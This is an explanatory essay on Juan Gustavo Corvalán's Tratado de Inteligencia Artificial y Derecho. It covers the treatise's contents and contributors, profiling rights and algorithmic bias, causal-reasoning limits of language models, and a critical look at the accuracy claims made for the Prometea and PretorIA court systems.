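# Juan Gustavo Corvalán's Tratado de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho

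## The treatise and its director

The *Tratado de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, directed by Juan Gustavo Corvalán, is an Argentine collection of essays by about fifty people on artificial intelligence and the law. La Ley, a Buenos Aires legal publisher owned by Thomson Reuters, published it in 2021. In Argentine legal publishing, a *tratado*, or treatise, is a large systematic work on one field that judges and practising lawyers consult more often than they read through. The essays in this one cover subjects from the ethics of automated decisions and the protection of personal data to courts, tax offices and criminal investigation.

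The treatise came out a year after OpenAI's text-writing system GPT-3, which appears in one of the book's chapter titles, and about a year before ChatGPT brought such systems to the general public. The European Union had not yet adopted its AI Act. Most of the treatise's readers had encountered AI, if at all, through recommendations on a social network or a sorting tool in a government office.

### Two volumes, perhaps three

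Two volumes have a published table of contents. Volume I covers concepts, human rights, bias, ethics and personal data. Volume II covers the justice system, public administration, tax, security and criminal law.

La Ley's flyer for Corvalán's treatise advertises infographics on three subjects that neither table of contents includes: UNESCO's first draft recommendation on the ethics of AI, a European Parliament resolution on civil liability for AI, and the use of AI in traffic accidents. The flyer does not list any item under a numbered volume. A third volume would explain the mismatch, and there is some reason to suspect that La Ley at least planned one. Two of the three subjects concern compensation for harm, neither known volume has a part on that, and it would be odd for a general treatise on AI and law to omit it.

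But the flyer is imprecise even about the material that did appear. It lists a title on decisions about people's liberty in criminal proceedings as an infographic, while volume II has it as an essay by seven authors. It also lists a piece on public policy as an animation, while volume I has it as an infographic, so La Ley may have distributed some of the visual material outside the printed books. The three items may have reached readers that way or not at all. It is unclear whether a third volume or any edition later than 2021 exists.

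Two other books are easy to confuse with this treatise. Angelo Viglianisi Ferraro's *Tratado de inteligencia artificial y derecho en el nuevo milenio* (2022) has nearly the same title, but it is a separate work with a different director, published by Ediciones Olejnik in Santiago, Chile. Cecilia Danesi's *Inteligencia artificial, tecnologías emergentes y derecho 3* (2022) could be mistaken for the missing volume because it has a 3 in its title and Corvalán is one of its authors. It is the third book in Danesi's own series, from another publisher, Hammurabi.

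### Corvalán before and after 2021

Corvalán holds a doctorate in legal sciences and took up the subject while working in the justice system. The byline of his article *Prometea* (2020) lists him as deputy attorney general for administrative and tax matters of the City of Buenos Aires, a senior post in the city's public prosecutor's office. It also lists him as co-director of the Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (IALAB) at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) law school. The two institutions jointly created Prometea, a system for drafting and sorting legal documents. Corvalán helped make the system, which the article describes.

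He had also written *Perfiles digitales humanos* ("Human digital profiles"), a book on protecting personal data when automated systems process it. The book comes up twice in the treatise, once in a chapter whose subtitle translates as "Episode reloaded" and once in an infographic that presents it alongside a European Parliament study. In 2020 he and Daniela Dupuy, a Buenos Aires prosecutor who specialises in computer crime, directed *Cibercrimen III*, a collection on AI in criminal law and procedure. Daniel Pastor, who holds a chair in those subjects at UBA, wrote its prologue. Dupuy and Pastor both later contributed essays to volume II of the treatise.

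His later posts are harder to date. An undated profile in Cutral Co al Instante, a news site from his home town in Patagonia, describes him as director of IALAB, where he was previously co-director, and as academic director of postgraduate programmes at UBA, the Collège de Paris and the University of Salamanca. It lists a master's degree in artificial intelligence as well as his doctorate, and quotes his view that rejecting AI is "the worst thing we can do as a society". It is unclear from the profile whether he still holds the prosecutor's post. He has continued to publish with contributors to the treatise. He and María Victoria Carro, who worked with him on a chapter of volume I, contributed to a Spanish-language treatise on the EU's AI Act, and he published with Mariana Sánchez Caparrós, who wrote on discrimination in volume I, as recently as 2025.

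### How the book is built

Each volume has three parts. Volume I divides its parts into five numbered chapters. Volume II divides its part on justice into two numbered chapters and leaves the parts on administration and criminal law undivided. Each chapter is a group of separate essays under one heading.

Corvalán opens most of these chapters himself. He begins volume I with a "prelude" whose title borrows Bugs Bunny's catchphrase, and he introduces its next three chapters and both justice chapters in volume II with short "interludes". Their titles are playful and full of references. One mentions Dr Jekyll, Mr Hyde, the Roman god Janus, an invisible gorilla and a Borges character with a perfect memory, and another mentions Mark Twain, Winston Churchill and Homer Simpson. Judging by the page numbers, the interlude on ethics is two pages long and the longest opening in volume I is about ten.

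Three kinds of material follow these openings. Most of it is conventional legal scholarship, including Marcos López Oneto's essay of about ninety pages on the foundations of a universal "law of artificial intelligence". Infographics, usually a page or two each, appear between the essays and summarise a European study, a type of bias or a particular computer system. Volume II also prints two working documents, instructions on data governance and a protocol on algorithmic governance. The protocol covers how to keep a system traceable, explainable and reliable while a team designs, builds and deploys it. Institutions normally keep such documents in their files. Their inclusion here, alongside two infographics on PretorIA, a tool for Colombia's Constitutional Court, suggests that the book grew out of a laboratory's work building systems as well as out of legal scholarship.

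Corvalán's name is on 24 of the 50 items in the two tables of contents, but that figure mixes very different kinds of credit.

| Corvalán's role | Volume I | Volume II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole author, prelude or interlude | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Sole author, full essay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Co-author | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Director of an infographic or comparative table | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| All items | 14 | 10 | 24 |

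Only one full essay appears under Corvalán's name alone. It is in volume I, on the limits of AI, and the table of contents credits Carro as collaborator. He co-authored six pieces, including the two working documents, which have six and seven signatories. The other four are an introduction to AI's basic concepts, a study of platforms' privacy policies, a study of digital profiles, and a chapter on automated decisions in public administration. He also co-directed two infographics, one with Nieves Macchiavelli and one with Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini. In the part on security and criminal law, he signed only an infographic.

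Corvalán wrote or co-wrote 13 of the treatise's 38 texts, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a statement of his opinions. Still, the pieces he signed, alone or with others, take up a considerable part of volume I, about 230 of its nearly 700 pages according to its page numbers. The published contents of volume II have no page numbers, so his share of that volume cannot be calculated in the same way.

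### The other contributors

The authors come from several professions. Mario Adaro, who co-wrote an essay on "cyber-ethics", is a judge on the supreme court of Mendoza province. Dupuy is a prosecutor and Pastor an academic lawyer. Gerardo Simari, one of Corvalán's two co-authors on the conceptual introduction, is a computer scientist. Including him seems sensible, since lawyers tend to make mistakes early in their accounts of machine learning, and a technical co-author is the obvious way to prevent them.

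It is difficult to say exactly how many of the contributors belonged to Corvalán's own laboratory, IALAB, because the tables of contents give names without affiliations. One indication is how many of them worked on the postgraduate course on AI and law that IALAB has run at UBA under Corvalán's direction. The edition from the first period of the pandemic had more than sixty teaching staff. Excluding Corvalán, 49 people are credited with a written text in the treatise, if Carro is counted, and 21 of them taught on the course or helped to run it. These 21 include Adaro, Dupuy, Pastor and Simari, so the overlap suggests shared professional ties rather than employment at the laboratory.

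The inner group is much smaller. Carina Papini and Giselle Heleg were two of the course's three academic coordinators in that edition. At least one of them worked on each of the eleven visual pieces Corvalán directed, and Papini also co-wrote four of his six joint texts. The third coordinator, Antonella Stringhini, co-signed the protocol on algorithmic governance.

Legal treatises usually draw on the director's colleagues. This doesn't count against the quality of the essays, but it makes agreement between chapters weaker evidence for a view. If several contributors to volume II endorse the same approach to automation in the courts, they may have taught it together, and in some cases built it together, before they wrote about it.

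### Reception

There is little evidence of how other lawyers received the treatise. The clearest is a footnote in Santarelli (2022), an article in the daily *La Ley* of 16 September 2022, which refers readers to the treatise, alongside a second work on law and technology, for a comprehensive treatment of the problems of AI. Santarelli was a professor of civil and consumer law at UBA and dean of law at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. The recommendation came within about a year and a half of publication, which suggests that the book had quickly become the general reference to cite. But it is a single footnote in a periodical from the same publisher, and Santarelli doesn't discuss any of the book's arguments in it.

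Treatises mostly attract citations of that kind, which don't show whether anyone has tested the contents. No independent critical review of the two volumes has come to light, nor has a syllabus from outside Corvalán's circle that assigns them. A legal periodical reviewed his earlier book, but the reviewer was Papini, who later co-wrote its sequel for the treatise. It is safest to conclude that Argentine lawyers know the work and cite it. Any stronger claim about its influence on courts or legislators would need a different kind of evidence.

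### Machine learning, language models and black boxes

Much of the treatise depends on a few technical ideas, and Corvalán's 2020 article shows how he understands them. In it, he adopts a United Nations description of artificial intelligence as a "constellation of processes and technologies" that lets computers take over or assist with particular tasks. The description is deliberately loose, so it covers both an old-fashioned *expert system*, in which people write the rules ("if the deadline has passed, reject the appeal") and the computer applies them, and systems that nobody programmed rule by rule.

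In *machine learning*, developers give a program many examples instead of writing the rules, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit the examples. In *supervised* learning, each example includes the right answer. To build a tool that picks out urgent health claims, staff would label a few thousand past claims as urgent or not, and the program would find the combinations of words that go with each label. It could then sort new claims. A "prediction" here is an estimate based on past answers. As Corvalán describes it, Prometea's predictive function matches a new case with earlier ones and proposes the solution they received. He adds that predictions improve with more earlier cases, which is generally right if the old cases resemble the new one and their outcomes were sound. If past decisions treated one group of people unfairly, a program that learns from them will tend to do the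 same.

A *language model* is a machine-learning system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from those before it. By doing this repeatedly, the model can produce whole paragraphs, answer questions or draft a document. GPT-3 was the best-known example when the treatise appeared. The basic training task does not require the output to be true, so a fluent legal citation from such a model still needs checking.

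A *black box* is a system whose path from input to output people cannot follow well enough to explain a result. Expert systems rarely have this problem, because people can read their rules. Large machine-learning models often do, because what they have learned is spread over millions or billions of numbers, none of which means much on its own. In 2020, Corvalán argued that where health, liberty, security or other fundamental rights are at stake, designers must avoid black boxes, and people must be able to get an "understandable explanation" of the criteria behind a result. He said that Prometea met this demand because its algorithms are *traceable*, meaning that there is a technical way to determine, step by step, how they arrive at an output.

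Tracing a system's steps is not quite the same as explaining its decision. An engineer can record every multiplication a large neural network performs, but even a complete and accurate record won't help a person understand why an office refused them a benefit. The gap between a trace and an explanation is very wide for a language model, but it is small for a system that follows written rules or matches keywords, and Corvalán could reasonably pass over it for systems of that kind.

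## Artificial intelligence, its limits and individual rights

Corvalán, Gerardo Simari and Laura Díaz Dávila open Volume I with a conceptual chapter of more than fifty pages, and in its title they call AI "the revolution of revolutions". In his earlier book, *Perfiles digitales humanos*, Corvalán had divided the field into weak AI, which handles bounded tasks, and strong AI, which would match general human intelligence. GPT-3 fitted that division badly because OpenAI trained it only to predict text, yet it could also translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each. This is probably why Corvalán, a lawyer, gave it so much attention when he was writing in 2020 and 2021.

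### Correlation and cause

Corvalán's essay on the limits of AI, written in collaboration with María Victoria Carro, is about sixty pages long. Its subtitle translates as "Correlations, causality, Shakira, GPT-3 and Alice in Wonderland", so he evidently considered the difference between correlation and cause central. Two things are correlated if they tend to occur together. One causes the other if changing the first would change the second. A program that learns from past examples learns the correlations in them, which can be excellent for forecasting but still mislead anyone who wants to know why something happened.

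Suppose a court trains a program on old files to predict which claims for medical cover will succeed. In those files, private law firms won 70 of their 100 claims and public defenders won 40 of theirs, so the program correctly uses a private firm's name as a predictor of success. But private firms can turn weak cases away, while public defenders mostly can't. Suppose also that 80 of the private firms' claims were strong on the medical facts, compared with 20 of the public defenders', and that the choice of lawyer made no difference to a claim's chances: strong claims won 80% of the time and weak ones 30%, whoever filed them. The private firms would then win 64 strong claims and 6 weak ones, and the public defenders 16 strong claims and 24 weak ones, which gives the same totals of 70 and 40.

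The program can't detect this if nobody recorded how strong each claim was. The mistake matters once people act on the scores. A claimant who borrows money to hire a private firm gains nothing from it, and a court that takes high-scoring files first leaves people who couldn't afford a lawyer until last.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a test of how well AI agents analyse data, sorts such questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Association covers whether private firms win more often, while intervention covers whether this claimant's chances would rise if she changed lawyers. Counterfactuals rank above both and concern what would have happened if the past had been different. A lawyer relies on a counterfactual when she argues that her client would have escaped injury if the driver had braked.

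GPT-3 learned from text alone. Text contains many true causal statements, so a model can repeat that smoking causes cancer without being able to work out a cause from new figures. In *Inteligencia Artificial GPT-3, Pretoria y Oráculos Algorítmicos en el Derecho*, Corvalán (2020) discussed GPT-3's first results alongside causality, predictive capacity and PretorIA, the Colombian court tool. He concluded that people exercise their skills with help from "algorithmic oracles", roughly systems that answer questions, and that the way people train those systems shapes and constrains how they use their skills.

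On that basis, he seems to identify two limits: learning correlations is different from learning causes, and these systems are assistants that depend on their training. It would go too far to say he claims that no language model could ever reason about causes.

### Newer models and the causal limit

Carro and Simari later tested the causal limit. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave three language models 1,000 sets of invented patient records in which a treatment had no apparent effect. In a typical case, 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who didn't. The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, and its ratings averaged 76. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0 in 4.6% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 20.5%.

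Carro and colleagues conclude that the result favours the view that such models reproduce causal language without understanding it. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because all three models date from 2024 and the researchers did not prompt them to reason step by step. The researchers acknowledge that models may also avoid the extreme ends of a rating scale, which is where the only correct answer was in this study.

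Good scores can also mislead. *CausalFlip* (2026) argues that models often do well on reasoning tests by matching the wording of a question to a likely answer. It therefore splits paired questions between training and testing so that a model relying on this shortcut gets the test question wrong. Leban and colleagues instead address memorisation by generating new data and new stories. On their tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%. There were only 34 such tasks in each of three runs, but they included questions that the data could not settle, where the correct response was to decline to answer.

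Models do much worse when they have to find the cause themselves than when they are told which effect to check. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) told AI agents that a production system's output had fallen. The agents had 15 experiments, with about 25 controls to choose from, to find the cause and recommend a repair. GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault adequately in 43% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4%. When the fault had two independent causes, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair only 6% of the time. Opus 5.5 and Gemini had scored 98% and 96% on simpler questions that specified which effect to check. Knowledge of the field helped little because Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' roles at random, which makes the test harder in that respect than most real investigations.

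Corvalán's limit therefore still holds for data. If the court's files don't record the strength of each claim, a better model can only detect the gap and report that the question can't be answered. The limit has largely disappeared as a general limit on language models, at least for the best ones when someone poses the question and supplies the evidence. But a court can't rerun an accident fifteen times, and the models remain unreliable at deciding what to investigate, which is a good part of a lawyer's work on a disputed accident.

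### Bias and false positives

Algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in errors or results that disadvantages a group, can enter a system at several points. For example, a benefits office may want a program to flag possible fraud. Its *data* may cover some neighbourhoods far more thoroughly because inspectors went there more often. The *labels* may be unfair if staff recorded the same muddled form as fraud for one claimant and as a mistake for another. The *choice of target* can also distort the result if the office trains the program to predict past penalties instead of fraud, because penalties also depend on who could afford to appeal. Finally, bias can enter through *use*, since one caseworker might treat a flag as a reason to read the file while another might stop the payments.

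Suppose the program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who broke the rules | 100 | 300 |
| Honest people | 900 | 700 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of rule-breakers flagged | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate (wrong flags ÷ honest people) | 4.4% | 17.1% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program catches the same share of rule-breakers in each, but it wrongly flags honest people in group B nearly four times as often. The office can correctly cite the first two percentages to defend the program, while an honest claimant from group B can just as correctly cite the third to attack it.

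Better programming alone won't remove the conflict. The program makes four wrong flags for every six correct ones, so group B, with three times as many correct flags, also has three times as many wrong ones, spread among fewer honest people. As long as the program makes mistakes and the groups differ in how many people broke the rules, the office cannot equalise all three percentages, and someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, involved the same conflict.

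The figure of 300 also needs checking. If it comes from past inspections and inspectors visited group B three times as often, the two groups may have cheated at the same rate. Some of the 40 "honest" people flagged in group A would then be rule-breakers who were never caught.

### Four essays on discrimination

María Caraballo's essay in volume I concerns inequity and discrimination in black boxes. A claimant sees only her own result, while the office has the figures for everyone, so she may be unable to show that the program treats her group worse. Transparency about one decision wouldn't solve this, because a pattern of discrimination only shows up across many decisions.

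Mariana Sánchez Caparrós links the doctrine of *suspect categories* to preventing and mitigating algorithmic discrimination, which suggests intervening before a system does harm as well as providing a remedy afterwards. In Argentine constitutional law, these categories are grounds such as religion or national origin, and judges presume that a distinction based on one of them is unlawful unless whoever made it can justify it. The doctrine is harder to apply to software than to a statute because developers can delete the column for sex from a dataset but keep one for career breaks, which gives much of the same information.

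Pamela Tolosa asks in her title whether the law can do anything about gender stereotypes and bias in algorithms. She wrote about the subject again with Camila Dibo in 2022, in Danesi's collection, drawing on behavioural economics, which studies the mental shortcuts behind people's judgements. They also discussed the case of Mirta Sisnero, who wanted to drive buses in the city of Salta, where the companies hired only men. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in her favour in 2014. A hiring program trained on those companies' records would have learned that successful applicants are men, and would have accurately predicted whom the companies would hire. Tolosa and Dibo also considered whether algorithms might help to correct stereotypes, so Tolosa doesn't seem to see the technology only as a threat.

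Nieves Macchiavelli goes further in that direction, presenting algorithms as an "effective tool" for protecting fundamental rights in cases of gender violence. She and Corvalán also directed an infographic on mobile apps that accompanies her essay. If a tool wrongly rates a woman as safe, she may be killed, whereas a false alarm may waste a police visit or lead a court to restrict a man who posed no threat. A higher false-positive rate may therefore be acceptable in an alarm than in a fraud check, but restricting someone's liberty still needs its own justification.

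The causal effect of such tools is easy to misjudge. Women who install an alarm app may already face more danger than women who don't, so a simple comparison could make a useful app look harmful. The technology also enables new forms of abuse. La Ley's flyer for Corvalán's treatise includes an infographic on "perverse applications", about a bot that made fake nude images of underage girls.

### From collected data to a human digital profile

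*Human digital profile* is Corvalán's term for the picture of a person that automated systems infer from data. In *Perfiles digitales humanos* he described a process that starts with collecting and storing data. Companies then build profiles, keep updating them, compare them with one another, and finally transmit or auction them. In an advertising auction, companies bid in a fraction of a second to show an ad to a person with a particular profile.

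A profile can contain inferences about a person as well as recorded facts. If a woman's phone shows that she has stopped commuting, her searches include debt advice and she has begun to pay bills late, a system may conclude that she has lost her job. A lender could then raise the price of a loan, and a shopping site could show her cheaper goods. Yet she never told anyone that she was unemployed, and she may be working from home. The same inference could also lead a public office to offer her help. Corvalán called the part of volume I on personalisation "the third artificial self" and wrote of its "bright and dark sides".

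Ordinary data rights fit such conclusions poorly. She can correct a wrong address, but it is harder to correct a probability, and she can't ask for access to a profile she doesn't know exists. In the book, Corvalán discussed access, correction and consent, and then added rights specific to profiling:

- a right not to be the subject of a profile at all;
- a right not to face decisions based solely on a profile made with AI;
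- a right to keep sensitive data, such as health or religion, out of profiling;
- a right to know what a profile or score consists of, and the conditions and criteria behind it;
- a right to know whether a company auctions profiles.

He also covered deletion of a profile and rejected tacit consent. He and Carina Papini wrote the book's sequel as a chapter of the treatise, "Episode reloaded", which runs to about fifty pages, so the list is the best guide to the rights they had in mind together. Its first two items are in tension, because a rule about decisions based solely on profiles would apply to far fewer decisions if everyone could refuse profiling altogether. The second right is also easy to evade, since a company can have an employee approve each result without reading it.

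Consent depends on people understanding what they agree to. Corvalán, Papini and Carla De Berti devoted a chapter to platforms' privacy policies and proposed ways to improve protection. A table compares Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, FaceApp, Google, LinkedIn and TikTok. FaceApp, which edits photographs of faces, is a sensible inclusion because a face can identify someone for life. Comparing services one by one has limits when two share an owner, as Facebook and Instagram did. A user who read both policies separately could still miss what the company might learn by combining the data.

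The platforms have revised their policies since 2021, and Twitter has become X, so the table is now mainly a historical record. Regulators could still use the method, asking the same questions of every service each year. It can't replace an inspection, because a company may not handle data as its policy promises.

### Innovation, but not "at any cost"

Corvalán's short opening to the ethics chapter is titled "Hungry for AI? Innovate, yes; at any cost, no". The title puts support for innovation before the limit on it, which reflects his priorities, and he has been fairly consistent about them. *Inteligencia artificial* (Corvalán, 2018) had already set AI's challenges beside its opportunities and introduced Prometea as Latin America's first AI in the service of justice. His enthusiasm grew after ChatGPT. Wierzba's *Rol de la Universidad en la educación de los futuros expertos jurídicos* describes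 him as one of generative AI's leading promoters in the legal field and quotes his 2023 suggestion that it could bring a "new renaissance" by strengthening collective intelligence.

Most of the ethics chapter shares his practical outlook. Mario Adaro and Marisa Repetto argue for an "ecosystem" of digital governance, and Jorge Vilas Díaz Colodrero wants governments to adopt AI as a public policy, to promote its potential and reduce its risks. Antonio Anselmo Martino's essay on ethics and intelligent systems is the longest treatment of the subject, at about fifty pages.

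Three essays in the opening chapter raise larger questions. Henoch Aguiar calls AI "two-faced" and asks whether it will bring freedom or slavery. Corvalán uses the same image in his interlude on bias, where he invokes Janus and Dr Jekyll, but he seems to see it as a reason for good design and legal safeguards. Aguiar's alternatives leave less room for compromise. Andrés Gil Domínguez writes about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to take their bodies and minds beyond present human limits, and he puts the word "human" in "human rights" between question marks. In his list of profiling rights, Corvalán assumes that a profile describes a human being, well or badly. The list would need rethinking if technology changed what a human being is.

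Marcos López Oneto is harder to class as a sceptic. A book he published in 2020 is subtitled "Do we want to go on being human?", but his essay in the treatise is constructive. He looks for foundations for a universal law of AI in anthropology, philosophy, history and sociology as well as in law. Corvalán's approach to profiles is more incremental. He starts from existing data rights and adds to them where automation leaves a gap, which has an obvious advantage for a judge who must decide a case soon. López Oneto's project makes more sense if AI unsettles the assumptions that the existing rights share, and a list of additional rights can't establish whether it does.

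These larger questions may outlast objections based on what AI cannot do. Wierzba, a professor of civil law at UBA who is critical of AI in legal education, suspects that generative AI will eventually be able to produce novel legal solutions. If she is right, "not at any cost" will need a clearer explanation of which harms are unacceptable even when the system works well. Corvalán's rule against decisions based solely on profiles gives one answer, since it would protect people from accurate profiles as well as mistaken ones.

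## Courts, criminal justice and public administration

Before contributing to volume II, Luis Cevasco and Daniel Pastor helped to bring the AI system Prometea into use. Corvalán credits Cevasco's support in the Buenos Aires public prosecutor's office, and Pastor's encouragement, for the work that produced it. In the volume, Cevasco contributes notes towards an algorithmic reform of court procedure, and Pastor writes about moving "towards another idea of justice".

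### Prometea: from case file to draft opinion

Prometea began in 2017 in the office of the deputy attorney general for administrative and tax matters. That office gives the city's Superior Court of Justice an opinion on how to resolve a case before the judges decide it. In the early version that Corvalán described, a staff member opens a file and gives Prometea the case number by voice or chat. The program takes the case details from the court's website and offers a template for the subject, such as housing. The user answers several questions, and the program fetches the relevant laws and decrees and warns if a deadline has passed or a formal requirement is missing. Staff correct the draft before it goes for signature.

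The developers then turned to prediction, starting with more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's earlier opinions, which they grouped by topic. When a user enters a case number, Prometea finds the lower courts' rulings among more than 300,000 online documents, matches the case with earlier ones and drafts the opinion. Corvalán reports a 96% success rate, in under 20 seconds, for cases on housing, education and work. He doesn't say how many cases the team tested or what counted as a success.

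The system combines an expert system with machine learning. Written rules handle the questions and templates. For classification and prediction, the program suggests keywords from past documents, which lawyers accept, improve or discard.

In *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases*, the Colombian researchers Saavedra and Upegui (2021) note that a prosecutor who agrees with a draft need only sign it, so the human check could be thorough or very quick. Counting how often prosecutors change the proposed outcome would be the simplest way to find out, but no such count seems to exist.

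### Speed and accuracy

The best-known claims for Prometea concern time. Some come from Corvalán's article and others from an Inter-American Development Bank report.

| Task | Without Prometea | With Prometea | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 opinions on housing rights | 174 days | 45 days | Corvalán |
| Tax enforcement judgments in one month | 255 | 1,440 | Corvalán |
| Housing cases with a third party summoned | 190 days | 42 days | Development bank |
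| Requests to send a case to trial | 167 days | 38 days | Development bank |
| Resolution of a tender process | 90 minutes | 1 minute | Development bank |

It is unclear who timed the work behind the bank's figures. The first row also looks like a projection from a smaller batch, because the office issued only 912 non-criminal opinions in all of 2016. Large time savings are still plausible for repetitive documents, but they don't necessarily shorten a case by the same proportion, since most of its duration may be spent waiting for a hearing.

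The accuracy figures are weaker. The most detailed test concerned traffic accidents, where a defendant can escape liability if the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable event broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In August 2019, the developers gave Prometea 18 randomly chosen judgments from Buenos Aires Province, which it processed in four minutes. The developers then read the files and counted 17 correct answers (94.4%).

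Two of the 18 files were not about traffic accidents, and Prometea correctly referred them to a person. It got 15 of the 16 accident cases right, each time answering that the causal link was unbroken. Giving that answer in every accident case, without reading the file, would have been right at least as often.

The larger tests have the same problem. Corvalán also published the share of cases with an unbroken link in each jurisdiction, which lets readers estimate what the lazy clerk would have scored.

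| Test | Prometea | Always answering "unbroken" |
|---|---|---|
| First test, on the 400 judgments collected for training | 81.4% | 84.8% |
| After refinement, 86 judgments, apparently from the province | 96.5% | about 71% |
| 258 judgments from the City of Buenos Aires | 73.3% | about 91% |

The second row is the best evidence for Prometea. But Corvalán doesn't make clear whether the team kept those 86 judgments separate while refining the keywords, and a program will usually do well on cases used to refine it. He attributes the drop in the city to a lack of training on judgments from there, and expected more than 90% after further work, which would only have matched the clerk. He gives no figure for how many of the broken links Prometea finds, which a court would need to know.

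### PretorIA and the Colombian Constitutional Court

A *tutela* is a claim that anyone in Colombia can bring to protect a fundamental right, and a judge must decide it within ten days. Every decision then goes to the Constitutional Court, which picks a few to review. In 2019 the court received 620,242 files and issued 404 rulings from this process. Law students summarise promising files, and two justices, drawn by lot each month, choose the cases. The justices have wide discretion and need to give only brief reasons, and their choices cannot be appealed.

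The court wanted PretorIA to help before the justices choose cases. The program retrieves the lower judges' decisions, converts scanned paper into text and checks each text against categories that the court has defined. A category applies if, for example, the text contains two particular expressions but not a third. PretorIA lists the categories found in each decision and provides a search tool and statistics. It doesn't write a narrative summary or propose an outcome. Students and justices still read the decisions and choose the cases, and the court had no plans to cut the number of students.

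People wrote all of those rules, so PretorIA was not a machine-learning system when Saavedra and Upegui examined it in December 2020. The project had also dropped prediction, Prometea's main function. This is difficult to reconcile with publicity such as Corvalán's 2020 article, in which he wrote that machine learning had cut the time needed to select urgent cases at the court from 96 days to two minutes. Saavedra and Upegui connect IALAB's similar claims to a short trial of Prometea that ended in January 2019, in which the program analysed 2,016 decisions and suggested the 32 most urgent. In its own account of the trial, the court reported poor data, trouble with natural language, unsettled rights over the code, and variables that might introduce bias.

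Saavedra and Upegui conclude that the public image of the project's progress bore "no resemblance to reality". They blame this partly on confusion between a trial in Bogotá and a system in use in Buenos Aires. The program may well have taken two minutes to run, but the time saved means little unless it selected the right 32 cases, and it is unclear how many urgent cases it missed.

PretorIA's written rules are easy to audit, but they can only detect what the people who wrote them anticipated. This is a significant weakness because one of the court's criteria for selecting a case is that its subject is new. Claimants can still ask the court to consider a case, and certain officials can ask it to reconsider one it has passed over, so a case can still be selected if PretorIA misses a label. The court's technical staff planned to keep checking PretorIA against new batches of hand-labelled decisions,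 starting with about 2,500.

Critics in universities and civil society questioned the project's transparency in 2019, and the court held a workshop with some of them that July. It later said that the developers had not yet delivered the final code, and promised to publish the source code and tutorials once the tool was ready. Saavedra and Upegui were not very worried about personal data, since the court already received all the files.

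At the end of 2020, the court expected to start using PretorIA in 2021, and Prometea was fully operational in Buenos Aires. It is unclear how much either institution relies on its system today. *¿Puede una IA ser su señoría ilustrísima?* (Gajardo González, Quimbayo Ocampo and Domínguez Huencho, 2025) still cites Prometea as an example of AI's potential to make courts more efficient, but warns of bias and a lack of specific regulation. In an interview for *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (Sarasua, 2026), the law dean of Colombia's Universidad del Rosario, which managed the PretorIA project, says he wants AI to support judges' decisions and never replace them. Ortega Cruz, Rosendo Olivares and Portillo Juárez (2026) are more hostile, describing AI in Latin American courts as state "solutionism" that serves an economy in which data is capital.

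"Support" is a broad term, however. CEJA's *Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales de las Americas* (2025), a regional study of the courts, separates uses in managing court services from uses in judging. PretorIA falls between the two because it only organises documents but may influence which of 620,000 people get a hearing in the country's highest constitutional court.

### Oracles and the four postulates

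Corvalán introduces the volume's chapter on prediction with an interlude about "an era of artificial oracles". He had used the metaphor critically in 2018, when he compared COMPAS, the American risk-scoring tool, to Calchas, the seer of Greek myth, because the tool's developer kept its calculations secret. He asked readers to imagine two people disputing a debt of 20,000 pesos. The judge says he has considered various factors and rules that nothing is owed, but doesn't explain how he weighed them. Corvalán calls this a typical arbitrary judgment, which an appeal court would reject, and he sees no reason to accept one from a program.

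In 2020, Corvalán wrote of algorithmic oracles as aids to human skill, a more favorable use of the word than the earlier one. The two uses are compatible if the person consulting the oracle can check its answer. In the traffic cases, Prometea displays the pattern behind its result, such as fault on the victim's part, and a judge can check the file to see whether the victim was at fault. But even a well-explained prediction only estimates what courts tend to do, and a judge who must justify a ruling still needs a legal reason to rule the same way.

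The interlude that opens the volume offers "four postulates" for transforming justice with AI. Their text doesn't appear to circulate outside the book. Corvalán also made four points about Prometea to the Organization of American States, where he presented the system in August 2018, and these may or may not be the same:

- Institutions should redesign their procedures before automating them. Otherwise, Corvalán warns, they replace a paper bureaucracy with a digital one of clicks, windows, copying and pasting.
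- Prometea shows that a public body can develop AI itself and turn days of work into minutes.
- Automation should take over routine tasks without eliminating jobs, and institutions should retrain staff who struggle with the technology.
- AI in public bodies needs transparency, traceability, the widest possible access to information about algorithms, protection against discrimination and compulsory human supervision.

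The first point is probably the most useful to a court administrator. If a form asks for a document that the state already holds, a program that checks the form faster doesn't remove the unnecessary request.

### The two governance documents

Corvalán, Carina Papini, Osvaldo Pitrau and Verónica Quartesan signed both of the working documents in volume II. The first is a guide to data governance, which Corvalán calls the "oxygen" of AI, meaning that an institution has to divide up, standardise and organise its information before a program can use it. If one court files claims for medicine under "health" and another files them under "social insurance", a program trained on both courts' records will learn their filing habits as well as the law.

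The second document is a protocol on algorithmic governance built around four properties: *traceability*, *explainability*, *interpretability* and *reliability*. Corvalán had already demanded the first two in his 2018 article. Traceability means a step-by-step record of what a system did, and explainability means an understandable account of its criteria and their weight. In ordinary technical usage, interpretability means that people can follow how the model itself works, for instance by reading its rules, without a separate explanation afterwards, and reliability means that the system performs its task consistently, including on new cases. Neither document seems to be openly available.

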